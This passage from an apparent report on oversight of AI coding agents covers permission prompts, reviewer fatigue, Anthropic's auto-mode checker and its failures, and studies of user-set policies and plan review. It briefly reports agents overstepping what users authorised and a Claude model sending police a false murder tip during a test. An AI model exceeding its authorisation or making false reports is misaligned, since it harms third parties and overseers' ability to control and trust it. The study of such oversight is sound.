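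People also seem to supervise individual actions less when the work is harder. Among agents built by other companies, 87 per cent of tool uses on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it may start some checks that people would otherwise have to start.

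Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and holds the data, so independent studies would be valuable. Anthropic has acknowledged that a handful of laboratories hold most data on real use and often publish research on questions they chose themselves. In 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run studies on its usage data.

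### How many dangerous commands people catch

Researchers can check whether approvals are right only if they already know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command that did no harm if approved. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

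Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later group may also have contained more careless testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. None of the testers had their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the method it planned to replace.

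The checker, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to make a bad decision. A quick first check either allows the action or flags it for a second check, which reasons about whether a rule forbids the action, whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised it. The agent looks for another approach after a block, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

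Auto mode therefore splits "May the agent do this?" into several more specific questions. The hardest was whether the user had given permission. An early version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

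### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that human attention is limited and that every prompt uses some of it. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them difficult to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as too dangerous to run.

A language model then played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly rule-following, who each labelled the same actions. They agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, discounts agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan gave the reviewers different attitudes to risk, so their moderate agreement is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

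The tired reviewer was also simulated. Let *C* be the number of actions someone can review before getting tired. After *ℓ* reviews, the simulated person catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)].

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60 per cent of them at the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. A program scores the risk of each action, sends actions that score above a threshold to the reviewer, and lets the rest run. Turan tried different thresholds to find the safest.

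| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing every action was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. The result depends on the assumption that prompts tire people in this way, and Turan did not fit the curve to measurements of real reviewers.

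Results from Anthropic's testers provide some support for a decline in the catch rate during a session, but the testers did far worse than the simulated reviewer. Even early in a session, they caught only 17 per cent of dangerous actions, while the simulation's lowest possible rate was 20 per cent. Suppose a session contains four dangerous actions. If a program asks about only 20 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, a person who catches 17 per cent will stop 0.51 of them on average. If it asks about 100 actions, with two dangerous ones in each half, and the person's rate falls to 5 per cent in the second half, the person will stop only 0.44 on average. Asking about fewer actions helps in this example only because the program still includes most of the dangerous ones.

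### Answering in advance

People can also decide before the agent starts which types of action to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

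| Who decided | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model chose which actions needed the person's approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who saw the most prompts blocked the most, so more prompts don't always reduce safety. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. That may be one reason Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, although the tasks and participants were also very different.

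The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they postponed most of their decisions. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to decide on every action. Yan did not establish why the rates differed. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because later recruits all went into the group that set rules.

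It can also be hard to say which approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as going beyond the task, but many travellers might welcome it.

### Plans, commands and finished changes

The international experts who set AI safety research priorities in Singapore in 2026 recommend focusing human attention on chosen points. An organisation can combine approval at checkpoints, live monitoring, review of actions in batches and help from other AIs. The experts cite OpenAI's web agent Operator, which asks the user for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

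What a reviewer can notice depends on when the review happens and how much of the work it covers:

| What the person reviews | A problem this can catch | A problem this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood task or a missing test | A harmful command that is not in the plan |
| Each command, before it runs | An email or deletion that nobody can undo | A poor overall approach |
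| A batch of past actions | A pattern, such as repeated failures | Harm that has already become permanent |
| The finished change | Code that doesn't do what the user asked | A leaked password that left no trace in the code |

Some products use more than one of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. For the invoice program, the plan might be to correct the loop and run the invoice test. A reviewer could point out that other programs use the same code, so the agent should run their tests too. This is much harder to notice from a request to edit line 4.

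Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that many users read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch more mistakes when reviewing plans, since a user may reject a sound plan out of preference, and most single commands are harmless.

Developers also have trouble reviewing finished changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 per cent found changes that were large or spanned several files difficult to review, and 51 per cent had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had few records to review in a batch.

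Reviewing actions afterwards also works only if someone does it soon enough. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test on 18 July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October and that the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

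### Giving reliable agents more freedom

The experts in Singapore also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Current practice seems to depend more on the user. When Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation, compared with 2.1 per cent for differences between kinds of work. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

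A long record of approvals is poor evidence of reliability if nobody read the requests. Careful checks of a random sample would be better evidence. If an agent caused harm in 1 per cent of its actions, the chance of finding no harm in 300 of them would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A clean sample of 300 therefore makes a harm rate above 1 per cent unlikely, but ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000. The reviewers must be able to recognise harm, which Calibrated Collective Oversight also needs in order to adjust its level of caution. The sample supports more freedom only for similar work, so 3,000 safe edits to invoice programs would not show that an agent can be trusted to email customers.
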